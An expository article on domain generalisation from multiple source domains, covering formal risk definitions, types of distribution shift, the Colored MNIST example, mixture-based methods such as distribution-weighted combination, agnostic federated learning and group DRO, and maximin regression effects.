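# Domain generalisation from multiple source domains: methods and their assumptions about the test distribution

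## The problem of predicting in a domain without labels

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a predictor on labelled data from several domains, such as hospitals, image styles or writers of product reviews, and then using it in a new domain for which no labels exist. Standard supervised learning assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a predictor can lose most of its accuracy when they do not. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros with a classifier that recognises people in images. After training on the Caltech101 collection, the classifier was right 99.6% of the time on images from that collection and 11.8% of the time on images from another, LabelMe.

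A diagnostic model built at one research hospital often does worse at another. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, list some of the reasons, including differences in how staff collect specimens, in the batches of chemicals they use, and in patients' diets, surroundings and genes. Large hospitals can avoid the problem by training their own models, but a rural clinic with little data has to rely on a model from elsewhere.

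Blanchard, Lee and Scott first stated the problem formally in 2011, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted to automate a step in blood analysis in which pathologists separate one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, from the others by drawing boundaries by hand on scatter plots of cell measurements. The measurements vary so much between patients that pathologists must draw new boundaries for each one.

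### The formal problem

A domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For example, a hospital is a domain whose distribution covers which patients turn up and which diagnoses go with them. The learner has labelled samples from $K$ source domains, with distributions $P^1, \dots, P^K$, and wants to predict well in a test domain $P^*$ from which it has no labels. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) uses "task" instead of "domain", and papers that draw on causal inference usually use "environment".

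The risk of a predictor $f$ on a domain $P$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. With 0-1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

The aim is a small $R_{P^*}(f)$, and nobody can estimate that number without labels from $P^*$. The risks on the sources are easy to estimate, though, and the plainest approach uses nothing else. It puts all the source data together and minimises the average loss, ignoring which domain each example came from. This is pooled training, or pooled ERM, after the general principle of empirical risk minimisation. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write it as

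$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell\big(f(x_{ki}), y_{ki}\big),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples from source $k$. In this version every domain counts equally, whereas literally throwing all the examples into one pile gives a large hospital more weight than a small one. With unlimited data the formula minimises the risk on the average of the source distributions, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k P^k$.

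The goal must also specify which test domains might come up, and there are two usual ways to do this. Zhu and colleagues follow Blanchard in treating the test domain as a random draw from a meta-distribution $\mu$, a probability distribution over domains, so the goal is a small expected risk, $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[R_P(f)]$. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead fix a set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible domains and look for the predictor with the smallest maximum risk over the set, $\max_{P\in\mathcal{E}} R_P(f)$. They intend the set to be very large, and suggest that it could include a world with the Sun switched off. The two goals can favour different predictors. For example, a predictor that does very well in nine hospitals but fails in the tenth may have a lower average risk, but a higher maximum risk, than one that does moderately well in all ten.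 Source data alone cannot determine either quantity, because $\mu$ and $\mathcal{E}$ both cover domains that nobody has sampled.

In experiments, researchers stand in for the unlabelled test domain by holding out a labelled one. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. Most of this work uses four image collections. PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles. In one round of testing, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it, a model might be trained on photographs, art paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. VLCS combines 10,729 images from four older photo collections that have five classes in common. OfficeHome has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, shown as art, clip art, product shots without a background and ordinary photographs. DomainNet is much the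 largest, with 586,575 images in six styles and, according to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), 345 classes.

### Neighbouring problems

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalisation from domain adaptation, in which the learner has unlabelled data from the test domain during training. A team adapting a model to a particular hospital already has that hospital's patient records, without the diagnoses, and can fit the model to them. A team doing generalisation has to finish the model before it knows where the model will be used. Zhu and colleagues instead distinguish the two by their goals, with adaptation seeking low risk on one fixed domain and generalisation seeking low expected risk on a new random one. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since the 2011 method uses unlabelled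 test inputs at prediction time, though not in training, and people still count it as domain generalisation. If even a few labels from the test domain are available, the problem is usually called transfer learning.

Multi-distribution learning uses the same kind of data as domain generalisation but measures success differently. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, defines it as finding one predictor with a near-optimal worst-case guarantee over $k$ given distributions. Only those distributions count, so a model that performs well at all of five known hospitals has solved the problem even if it would fail at a sixth.

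Studies of robustness to image corruptions typically train a model on one homogeneous dataset and test it on corrupted versions of the same kind of image. Zhou and colleagues treat this as domain generalisation with a single source ($K=1$), and they note that single-source methods also run on several sources, because they do not need to know which domain an example came from. Several sources are useful because a learner can compare them. If a pattern is weaker in one hospital than in another, a learner with data from both, unlike one with data from a single hospital, has some warning that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

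### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is the distribution of the inputs and $P(Y\mid X)$ gives the label probabilities for a given input. Either factor can change between domains.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes. One hospital sees older patients than another, but two patients of the same age with the same test results have the same chance of disease in both. A single rule is therefore right everywhere, but Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, who gave the field its name in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), point out that the shift can still make predictions worse when the model is too simple to represent the true relation. For example, if the risk of disease follows a curve with age, a straight line fitted to younger patients will fit older ones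 poorly.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, more of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter, but the symptoms of influenza are the same. The probability of a label given an input does change, by Bayes' rule. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being sick if half of all patients are sick, but a 50% chance if a tenth are.

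Posterior drift, in the everyday sense, means that the same input has different label probabilities in different domains, as when two reviewers write the same words but one means three stars and the other four. Zhu and colleagues give a real example from a dataset on attitudes to age. Five annotators rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, no function of the sentence alone can be right for all five. Their formal definition is narrower than the everyday one because it requires the best prediction to differ between domains, not just the label probabilities. The distinction matters for error rates because the probabilities can change without changing the best prediction. For example, if the chance that a patient is sick falls from 90% to 80%, the best guess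 is still "sick".

### An example with colour and shape

Arjovsky and colleagues use a classifier for cows and camels to illustrate the danger of pooling source domains. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by using the landscape. Such a network fails when the cow is on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in the sources but can change or reverse in the test domain.

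Colored MNIST is a controlled benchmark built from images of handwritten digits, in which the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and colour tracks the label closely in training, but this association is reversed in the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the images to two binary features, shape and colour, which makes the problem small enough to work out by hand. In this version, the two labels are equally common, and once the label is fixed, whether shape agrees with it is independent of whether colour does.

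| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Error of the shape rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Error of the colour rule | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The shape rule predicts the label the shape indicates, and the colour rule does the same with colour. The error rates are computed from the stated probabilities, not measured on a trained network.

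Training on the pooled sources produces a classifier that relies on colour. With the two sources weighted equally, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape point to different labels, the odds that colour is the right one are $0.85\times0.25$ to $0.15\times0.75$, or about 65% to 35%, so the best pooled rule always follows colour. It errs on 15% of the source data and on 90% of the test domain. Kamath and colleagues get the same behaviour from the exact solution under squared loss. The colour rule is the best predictor of the labels in both sources, so the failure is not due to a bug or overfitting, and more data from those sources would not change it.

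The best rule for the test domain is to predict the opposite of the label that colour suggests, which gives a 10% error, but a learner would have to know that colour had reversed in order to use it. No rule that uses only shape and colour has a lower worst-case error over the three domains than the shape rule. In an equal mixture of source 1 and the test domain, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time and so carries no information, and no such rule can beat the shape rule's 25% error. A rule's error on the mixture is the average of its errors on the two domains, and the larger of those errors is at least the average, so its worst-case error is at least 25%.

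The example is a case of posterior drift. For an image whose colour indicates the first label and whose shape indicates the second, the probability of the first label is 75% in source 1, 57% in source 2 and about 4% in the test domain. The distribution of inputs also shifts, since colour and shape indicate the same label in 70%, 65% and 30% of images respectively. However, the correlation between colour and label can reverse without posterior drift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant in which digits are coloured at random and a selection step then keeps some pairs of colour and digit more often than others, at rates that differ between domains. Colour again agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, but the label probabilities given an image are the same in every domain, so the shift is pure covariate shift.

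Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that Colored MNIST is unusual among the seven datasets they compare. In the other six, a new domain changes how the images look but probably gives the learner no information about which label belongs to which image. For example, a picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph or a sketch.

### Why an assumption is unavoidable

Suppose that all the sources are identical and the test domain differs from them. A thousand copies of one hospital's data carry no information about how hospitals vary. Dwork and colleagues use this case to show that without some relation between the populations, good performance on a new one can be impossible to ensure. A simple example shows why. Let $f$ and $g$ be two yes-or-no predictors that fit the sources equally well but disagree on some inputs. One possible test domain consists entirely of patients on whom they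 disagree, with $f$ right about every one. Another has the same patients with the opposite labels, so $g$ is right about every one. A procedure that sees only source data makes the same choice in both cases, because the source data are the same. If it chooses $f$ or $g$, it is wrong about every patient in one of the two domains. If it chooses a third predictor, the error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

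Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, state that without information relating source and target, no rule based on the source controls the risk on the target. They credit this point to earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues.

Differences between sources help only by ruling out candidate predictors. Dwork and colleagues formalise this by fixing an error threshold $\beta$ and keeping every predictor in some class whose error is at most $\beta$ on each source. The source data give no reason to prefer one remaining predictor to another in an unknown domain, so in general a learner can guarantee only that it will do about as well there as the worst of them. In the colour-and-shape example, a threshold of 25% keeps both the colour rule and the shape rule, and the worst remaining predictor errs on 90% of the test domain. Lowering the threshold to 20% does not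 help, because it removes the shape rule and keeps the colour rule.

Even this modest guarantee requires a lot of data in the worst case. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of predictors is. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of labelled source examples must grow roughly with the product $Kd$, whereas in multi-distribution learning, where the predictor is judged only on the known domains, it grows with the sum $K+d$.

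Real test domains may well not be adversarial. Human bodies work in much the same way in a city and in the countryside, so a rule that holds in twenty hospitals will probably do reasonably well in the next. But this belief comes from knowledge of medicine, and the twenty datasets would look the same if it were false. Such assumptions are also easy to overlook. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that even choosing a method's settings requires one, because anyone who tunes a model on held-out source data assumes that the test domain resembles the sources.

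Researchers have tried several assumptions, and a method built on one can fail where another holds. One is that the test distribution is a mixture, or weighted average, of the source distributions, or is close to one. Another is that the domains share features, so that a representation of the input with the same distribution in every source will also work in the test domain. A third is that they share a prediction rule, one that is optimal in every domain given some representation of the input, as the shape rule is when the representation contains only shape. Some methods assume that the difference between the sources and the test domain can be simulated during training, for example by altering the images. Under the meta-distribution view, all domains, past and future, are random draws from one population. If no single rule fits every domain, a learner may assume that something known about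 the test domain at prediction time, such as its unlabelled inputs, indicates which rule to use. Even pooled training relies on the assumption that the best predictor for the combined sources is also a good one for the new domain.

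## The test domain as a mixture of the sources

A test population often contains the same groups as the training data, but in different proportions. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give the example of speech recognition. A developer may have an accurate model for each of several groups of speakers and want one for a broader public made up of those groups. The developer has data on every group but does not know what share of customers will come from each. Similarly, someone with good predictors of review scores for televisions, laptops and CD players may need one for electronics in general.

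The assumption is that

$$P^* = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k P^k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k = 1,$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are unknown. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the sources. For two hospitals, it contains every population that takes some share of its patients from one hospital and the rest from the other. Since each $P^k$ is a joint distribution, the assumption restricts labels as well as inputs. An input that occurs in no source cannot occur in the test domain. If patients with a certain test result have a 20% chance of disease in one hospital and a 30% chance in the other, their chance in any mixture lies between the two.

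The assumption gives a guarantee straight away. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so for any predictor $f$

$$R_{P^*}(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k R_{P^k}(f) \le \max_{k} R_{P^k}(f).$$

The risk of a predictor $f$ on a mixture of the sources is a weighted average of its risks on the individual sources, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum when all the weight falls on the source where $f$ does worst. If $f$ errs on at most 20% of patients in every source, it also errs on at most 20% in the test domain. The mixture assumption therefore excludes adversarial domains in which a predictor that does well on the sources is wrong about every patient.

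In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) conclude that minimising risk on the worst mixture of sources is the same problem as minimising it on the worst single source, so allowing for every mixture gives the same predictor as assuming that the test domain will be one of the sources. They also point out that guarding against the worst case can be needlessly cautious, since nobody expects an adversary to choose the test domain.

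### Combining separately trained predictors

Privacy rules or storage limits sometimes prevent a learner from pooling the data. For example, hospitals might share trained predictors but not patient records. Suppose the learner has one predictor $f_k$ for each source $k$, with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on that source. A fixed average of these predictors can fail badly even when every $f_k$ is perfect on its own source.

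Hoffman and colleagues prove this with an example that has only two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The first source contains only $a$, always with label 0, and the second contains only $b$, always with label 1. The first predictor always outputs 0 and the second always outputs 1, so each is perfect on its own source. A fixed average with weight $\alpha$ on the first predictor outputs $1-\alpha$ for both inputs. On an even mixture of the two sources, its expected absolute loss is

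$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha) + \tfrac12\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, build on a rule from their own earlier work, the distribution-weighted combination:

$$f_z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{z_k P^k(x)}{\sum_{j} z_j P^j(x)}\, f_k(x).$$

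Here $P^k(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in source $k$, and the $z_k$ are fixed non-negative numbers that sum to one. The fraction in front of $f_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from source $k$ if inputs are drawn from the sources in the proportions $z$. In the two-point example, $a$ never occurs in the second source, so the rule uses only the first predictor at $a$. It uses only the second predictor at $b$, and its loss on the even mixture is zero. The full version of the rule also mixes in a little of the uniform distribution to keep the denominator above zero, so the loss can be made as small as one likes but not exactly zero.

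When the label probabilities given an input are the same in all domains, a single choice of $z$ keeps the loss below $\epsilon + \delta$ on every mixture, for any $\delta > 0$. The learner does not have to know $\lambda$. The proof has two steps, which are easiest to see without the uniform term. First, consider the mixture whose weights are $z$ itself. For a convex loss, the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the losses, and summing over inputs gives

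$$R_{P_z}(f_z) \le \sum_k z_k R_{P^k}(f_k) \le \epsilon, \qquad P_z = \sum_k z_k P^k.$$

The second step is to choose $z$ so that $f_z$ has nearly the same loss on every source. Its loss is then nearly the same on every mixture, including $P_z$, where it is at most $\epsilon$.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a $z$ exists but gives no practical way to find it. According to Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, the original work left the search as a difficult open problem and simply used the true mixture weights in its experiments. Their 2018 paper solves

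$$\min_{z} \max_{k} \Big[ R_{P^k}(f_z) - \sum_j z_j R_{P^j}(f_z) \Big],$$

which makes the largest source loss as close as possible to the weighted average. For squared loss and cross-entropy loss, the expression in brackets is a difference of two convex functions of $z$. The algorithm replaces the subtracted function by its linear approximation at the current $z$, solves the convex problem that results, and repeats. It can get stuck, but the learner can tell when this happens, because the best achievable value is known to be close to zero.

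Without the condition on label probabilities, the guarantee can fail. If two sources contain only the same single input, with opposite labels, each has a perfect predictor, but every yes-or-no rule errs half the time on their even mixture. Hoffman and colleagues extend the guarantee to sources with different label probabilities, but the bound on the loss then grows with the differences. They also give a version that weights by the joint probability of input and label, and its guarantee holds for every mixture even under posterior drift. However, its scores for the different labels need not sum to one, and if the learner rescales them into probabilities, the guarantee again requires the sources to agree on label probabilities.

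The rule also needs the input probabilities $P^k(x)$, which a learner has to estimate, and errors in these estimates can undo its advantage. In the two-point example with equal $z$, the absolute loss rises from 0 to 0.1 if each estimate puts 10% of its source's probability on the wrong input. If each estimate is split evenly between $a$ and $b$, the rule becomes a fixed average with a loss of $\tfrac12$, and if the estimates are swapped, the loss is 1.

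Mansour and colleagues bound the loss using Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far one distribution departs from another. In the limiting case, which is the easiest to interpret, let $c$ be the largest factor by which any estimate overstates the probability of an input, and let $d$ be the largest factor by which an input's probability in the test domain exceeds its probability in the closest mixture of the estimated sources. The loss is then at most about $c\,d\,\epsilon$. With $c=2$ and $d=3$, it could be about six times as large as on the sources. If an estimate gives some probability to an input that its source never produces, as in the 10% case, $c$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

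The factor $d$ also covers test domains a little outside the hull. In an experiment on artificial data, Mansour and colleagues used four clusters of points. One source contained clusters 1, 2 and 3 in equal parts, the other contained 1, 3 and 4, and the test domain contained all four equally. No mixture of the sources matches the test domain, because clusters 1 and 3 make up two thirds of every mixture but only half of the test domain. However, the even mixture has a sixth of its points in each of clusters 2 and 4, compared with a quarter in the test domain, so with exact probabilities $d$ is at most 1.5. Each source predictor got at least one whole quadrant of the plane wrong, and the distribution-weighted rule avoided this by using the right predictor in each region.

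On real data, crude density estimates were good enough for the rule to work well. Hoffman and colleagues combined networks trained on three collections of digit images: house numbers from Google Street View and the handwritten digits of MNIST and USPS. They estimated densities on the networks' internal features and used 200 labelled images from each collection to find $z$. Over seven test sets, one for each collection and each combination of collections, the rule averaged 94.7% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for an equal average of the three networks and 94.6% for one network trained on the pooled data. On Office, a collection of photographs of office objects from three sources, the rule got 84.7%, the equal average 81.6% and the pooled network 83.6%. The rule beat the equal average and about matched pooled training, so it is most useful when pooling is impossible. All of these test sets were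 inside the hull by construction.

A neural network can also learn the weights directly. In *Best Sources Forward*, Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2018) train a classifier for each source and a branch that predicts which source an image came from, then weight the classifiers by the predicted probabilities. If these probabilities are accurate, they equal the fractions in the distribution-weighted rule, with $z$ set to the sources' shares of the training data. The branch therefore replaces the density estimates, but nothing in its training equalises the losses across sources, which the guarantee requires.

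Mancini and colleagues tested the network on domains that are not mixtures of the sources. On MNIST digits rotated by six angles, with each angle held out in turn, it averaged 92.0% accuracy, against 89.1% for the best earlier method. The largest gain was at 45 degrees, in the middle of the range, where the branch could combine sources with similar angles on both sides. On PACS it averaged 70.3%, against 67.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. The predicted weights may not explain much of that gain, since in a version without fine-tuning they averaged 65.7% over the four styles, against 65.3% for equal weights.

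### Training one model for the worst mixture

A learner with access to labelled data from every source can instead train a single model to do well on all mixtures. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, propose this for federated learning, in which many devices help to train a shared model while their data stay on the devices. Standard federated training weights each device by its number of examples, which depends on accidents such as whether a phone is charging or online. In their example, the training data come mostly from expensive phones. Technical users own 70% of these phones but only 5% of the phones in general use, so the model would suit a minority of the people who use it.

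Their method treats the mixture weights as unknown and solves

$$\min_{f} \max_{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k R_{P^k}(f).$$

Since the worst mixture is a single source, this is the same as minimising the largest source risk. The solution can differ from pooled training even with unlimited data. One of their examples has a single input, whose label is always 1 in the first source and is 1 half the time in the second. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Pooled training gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, for a loss of 0.29 on the first source and 0.84 on the second. Worst-case training gives it a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 on both. The loss on the second source falls, but the average over the two rises from 0.56 to 0.69.

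To solve the problem, Mohri and colleagues update the model and the weights together:

1. Draw examples from the sources and compute the model's loss on each source.
2. Change the model's parameters slightly so as to reduce the weighted loss, using the current $\lambda$.
3. Raise each $\lambda_k$ in proportion to the loss on source $k$, and then move to the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one.
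4. Repeat, and at the end take the average of the parameters over all the steps.

A source on which the model does badly gains weight, and the model improves on that source until another becomes the hardest. The final weights are therefore often spread over several equally hard sources, even though the worst mixture for any fixed model is a single source. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the gap to the best possible worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

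In their experiments, worst-case training modestly improved results on the worst source, but usually made them worse on other sources. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 413 training examples from people with doctorates and 32,148 from everyone else. Worst-case training raised accuracy on people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it on the others from 82.2% to 80.2%. For a language model trained on documents and conversations, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 97 to 86 on documents, but raised it from 63 to 78 on conversations. In a clothing-recognition task, it raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest of three classes, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy also rose slightly.

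The census example also shows a statistical difficulty. Since all the weight may fall on one source, a guarantee for every mixture is limited by the amount of data from the smallest source. In the bound that Mohri and colleagues prove, the sampling error depends on the size of that source, not on the total. They suggest merging similar devices into larger clusters when there are many devices.

### Group DRO and overfitting

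Large neural networks make the problem with small sources worse because they can memorise those sources. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO has the same worst-case objective as agnostic federated learning, but its sources are groups of examples that share both a label and an attribute suspected of misleading the model.

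The experiments used three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains such a word but still follows from the first.

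The training procedure resembles the one for federated learning but updates the group weights differently. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the loss, and rescales all the group weights to sum to one. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1 and the model held fixed, one update for each group changes the weights to about 31% and 69%. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

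With ordinary settings, group DRO did little on two of the three datasets. Worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both pooled training and group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 65.7% with pooled training and 66.4% with group DRO, and on Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. Both kinds of model fitted nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups. When the loss is close to zero on every group, so are the average and the maximum, and the two objectives no longer favour different models. The errors on small groups came from overfitting, which changing the training objective could not fix.

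Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularisation to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One form was a penalty on large parameter values, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. With this penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Pooled training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a model that cannot fit all the data gets the lowest average loss by fitting small groups poorly. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for pooled training.

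A later comparison followed a wider search over settings and added a third method, which draws examples from every group equally often. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Pooled training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
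| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, most of the improvement over pooled training came from balancing the groups, which requires no worst-case objective. MultiNLI is the best evidence for the objective itself, since equal sampling did slightly worse than pooled training there. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that when the loss is convex, the worst-case solution minimises the weighted average loss for some fixed set of group weights. When the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks, such weights may not exist. All three methods benefited from group labels in the validation data, because the experimenters stopped training when accuracy on the worst validation group was highest.

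Later work allows for errors in the source distributions as well as in the mixture weights. A hospital's 200 patients, for example, are only a sample of the patients it could have had. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, surround each observed source with a ball of similar distributions and protect against every mixture of distributions from these balls. They measure similarity by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the balls contain the true sources, the loss on any mixture of the true sources is at most the worst-case loss over this larger set. By linearity, the worst case is still the worst distribution in a single source's ball.

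Liu and colleagues credit two papers from 2025 with combining these kinds of uncertainty. Wang and co-workers used one radius for all the balls and needed every device to take part in every training round. Konti and co-workers let the radius vary, so that a source with little data can have a larger ball, but trained centrally. The 2026 method has variable radii and also works when only some devices take part in each round. The evidence for it is proofs and a simulation of market demand, so it is not yet clear how much the extra protection helps on real populations.

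### Inside or outside the hull

The mixture assumption is false in the colour-and-shape example. Worst-case training picks the colour rule, which errs on at most 20% of images in either source, over the shape rule, which errs on 25% in both. The colour rule is better for any mixture weights, because its error stays between 10% and 20% while the shape rule's stays at 25%. But the colour rule errs on 90% of images in the test domain, which is outside the hull of the sources. Matching that domain would require a negative weight on one source.

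Mohri and colleagues bound the loss in such cases by the worst-case loss plus a term proportional to the distance between the test domain and the nearest mixture. With 0-1 loss, this term can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here the nearest mixture is source 2, at a distance of 70 percentage points. The bound is therefore 20% plus 70%, or 90%, which is exactly the colour rule's error.

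The learner could solve this problem by sorting the same training images by whether colour agrees with the label, and treating the two groups as the sources. The test domain is then a mixture of the two, with 10% of its images from the group where colour agrees and 90% from the group where it disagrees. The colour rule is wrong about every image in the second group, while the shape rule is wrong about 25% of the images in each group, so worst-case training picks the shape rule. Sagawa and colleagues do the same when they group birds by background. Their large gains therefore depend on someone knowing in advance which feature is misleading and labelling it in the training data. A learner who knows only which hospital each patient came from cannot expect similar gains.

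Unlabelled data can give some evidence about whether a test domain is in the hull. The mean of any quantity in a mixture lies between its smallest and largest means in the sources. If the average patient is 40 years old in one hospital and 60 in the other, a clinic where the average is 75 cannot be a mixture of the two. In the colour-and-shape example, colour and shape indicate the same label in 70% of images in one source and 65% in the other, but in only 30% of test images, so unlabelled images alone show that the assumption fails. A more thorough check would look for weights that make the combined source inputs indistinguishable from the test inputs. If a classifier can reliably distinguish them whatever the weights, the test domain is outside the hull.

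Even if the test inputs match those of a mixture of the sources, the test domain may not be such a mixture, because the labels could still differ. A small labelled test sample would help, since every predictor's error on a mixture lies between its lowest and highest errors on the sources. A few dozen labelled test images would show that the colour rule's error is far above 20%.

Before any test data exist, a developer can hold out each source in turn and check whether it is a mixture of the others. In PACS, the sketches clearly are not, because no combination of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces a collection of sketches. Nor would a hospital be a mixture of the others if it had a type of scanner that none of them uses. The mixture assumption is more plausible for speech recognition if the developer can show that the training data cover every group of speakers in the new market,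 and that people in each group speak much as they do in the recordings.

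## Loosening the mixture assumption

A hospital whose patients are older than those of every source hospital is outside the hull, even if age and test results predict disease there exactly as they do elsewhere. The mixture assumption excludes this hospital because it restricts the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Some methods restrict only the labels. Others keep the mixture but build the domains from unobserved components, or allow sources to have negative weights.

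### Mixing only the label rules

Call the label probabilities given an input, $P(Y\mid X)$, a domain's label rule. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, assumes that

$$P^*(Y\mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, P^k(Y\mid X), \qquad q_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k = 1,$$

and lets the test inputs have any distribution. The learner estimates that distribution from unlabelled test inputs, so this is domain adaptation in the strict sense, but the weights $q_k$ remain unknown.

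Guo's assumption still requires the probability of each label at every input to lie between its lowest and highest values in the sources. It also requires the same weights at every input, whereas in an ordinary mixture the weights can vary with the input. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, every child in the combined population came from the first hospital, so only that hospital's label rule matters for children. Guo's assumption with equal weights would give the adult hospital's rule a weight of one half for children too. The assumption is therefore not simply a weaker version of the mixture assumption, although Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that the two coincide when all domains have the same inputs.

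The idea comes from linear regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, suppose that source $k$ has its own coefficient vector $b_k$ and look for one vector $\beta$ to use everywhere. They score $\beta$ by the variance it explains,

$$V_k(\beta) = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y - X^\top\beta)^2] = 2\beta^\top \Sigma\, b_k - \beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta,$$

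where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $Y$ has mean zero. A negative score means that $\beta$ does worse than always predicting the average. The maximin effect is the $\beta$ whose lowest score over the sources is as high as possible.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this $\beta$ is the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of the coefficient vectors, with squared distance measured by $b^\top\Sigma\, b$. The score is linear in $b_k$, so the worst source is as bad as the worst point of the hull. The score is also concave in $\beta$, so the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For fixed true coefficients $b$, the best choice is then $\beta = b$, which scores $b^\top\Sigma\, b$. Minimising this score over the hull gives the point nearest the origin.

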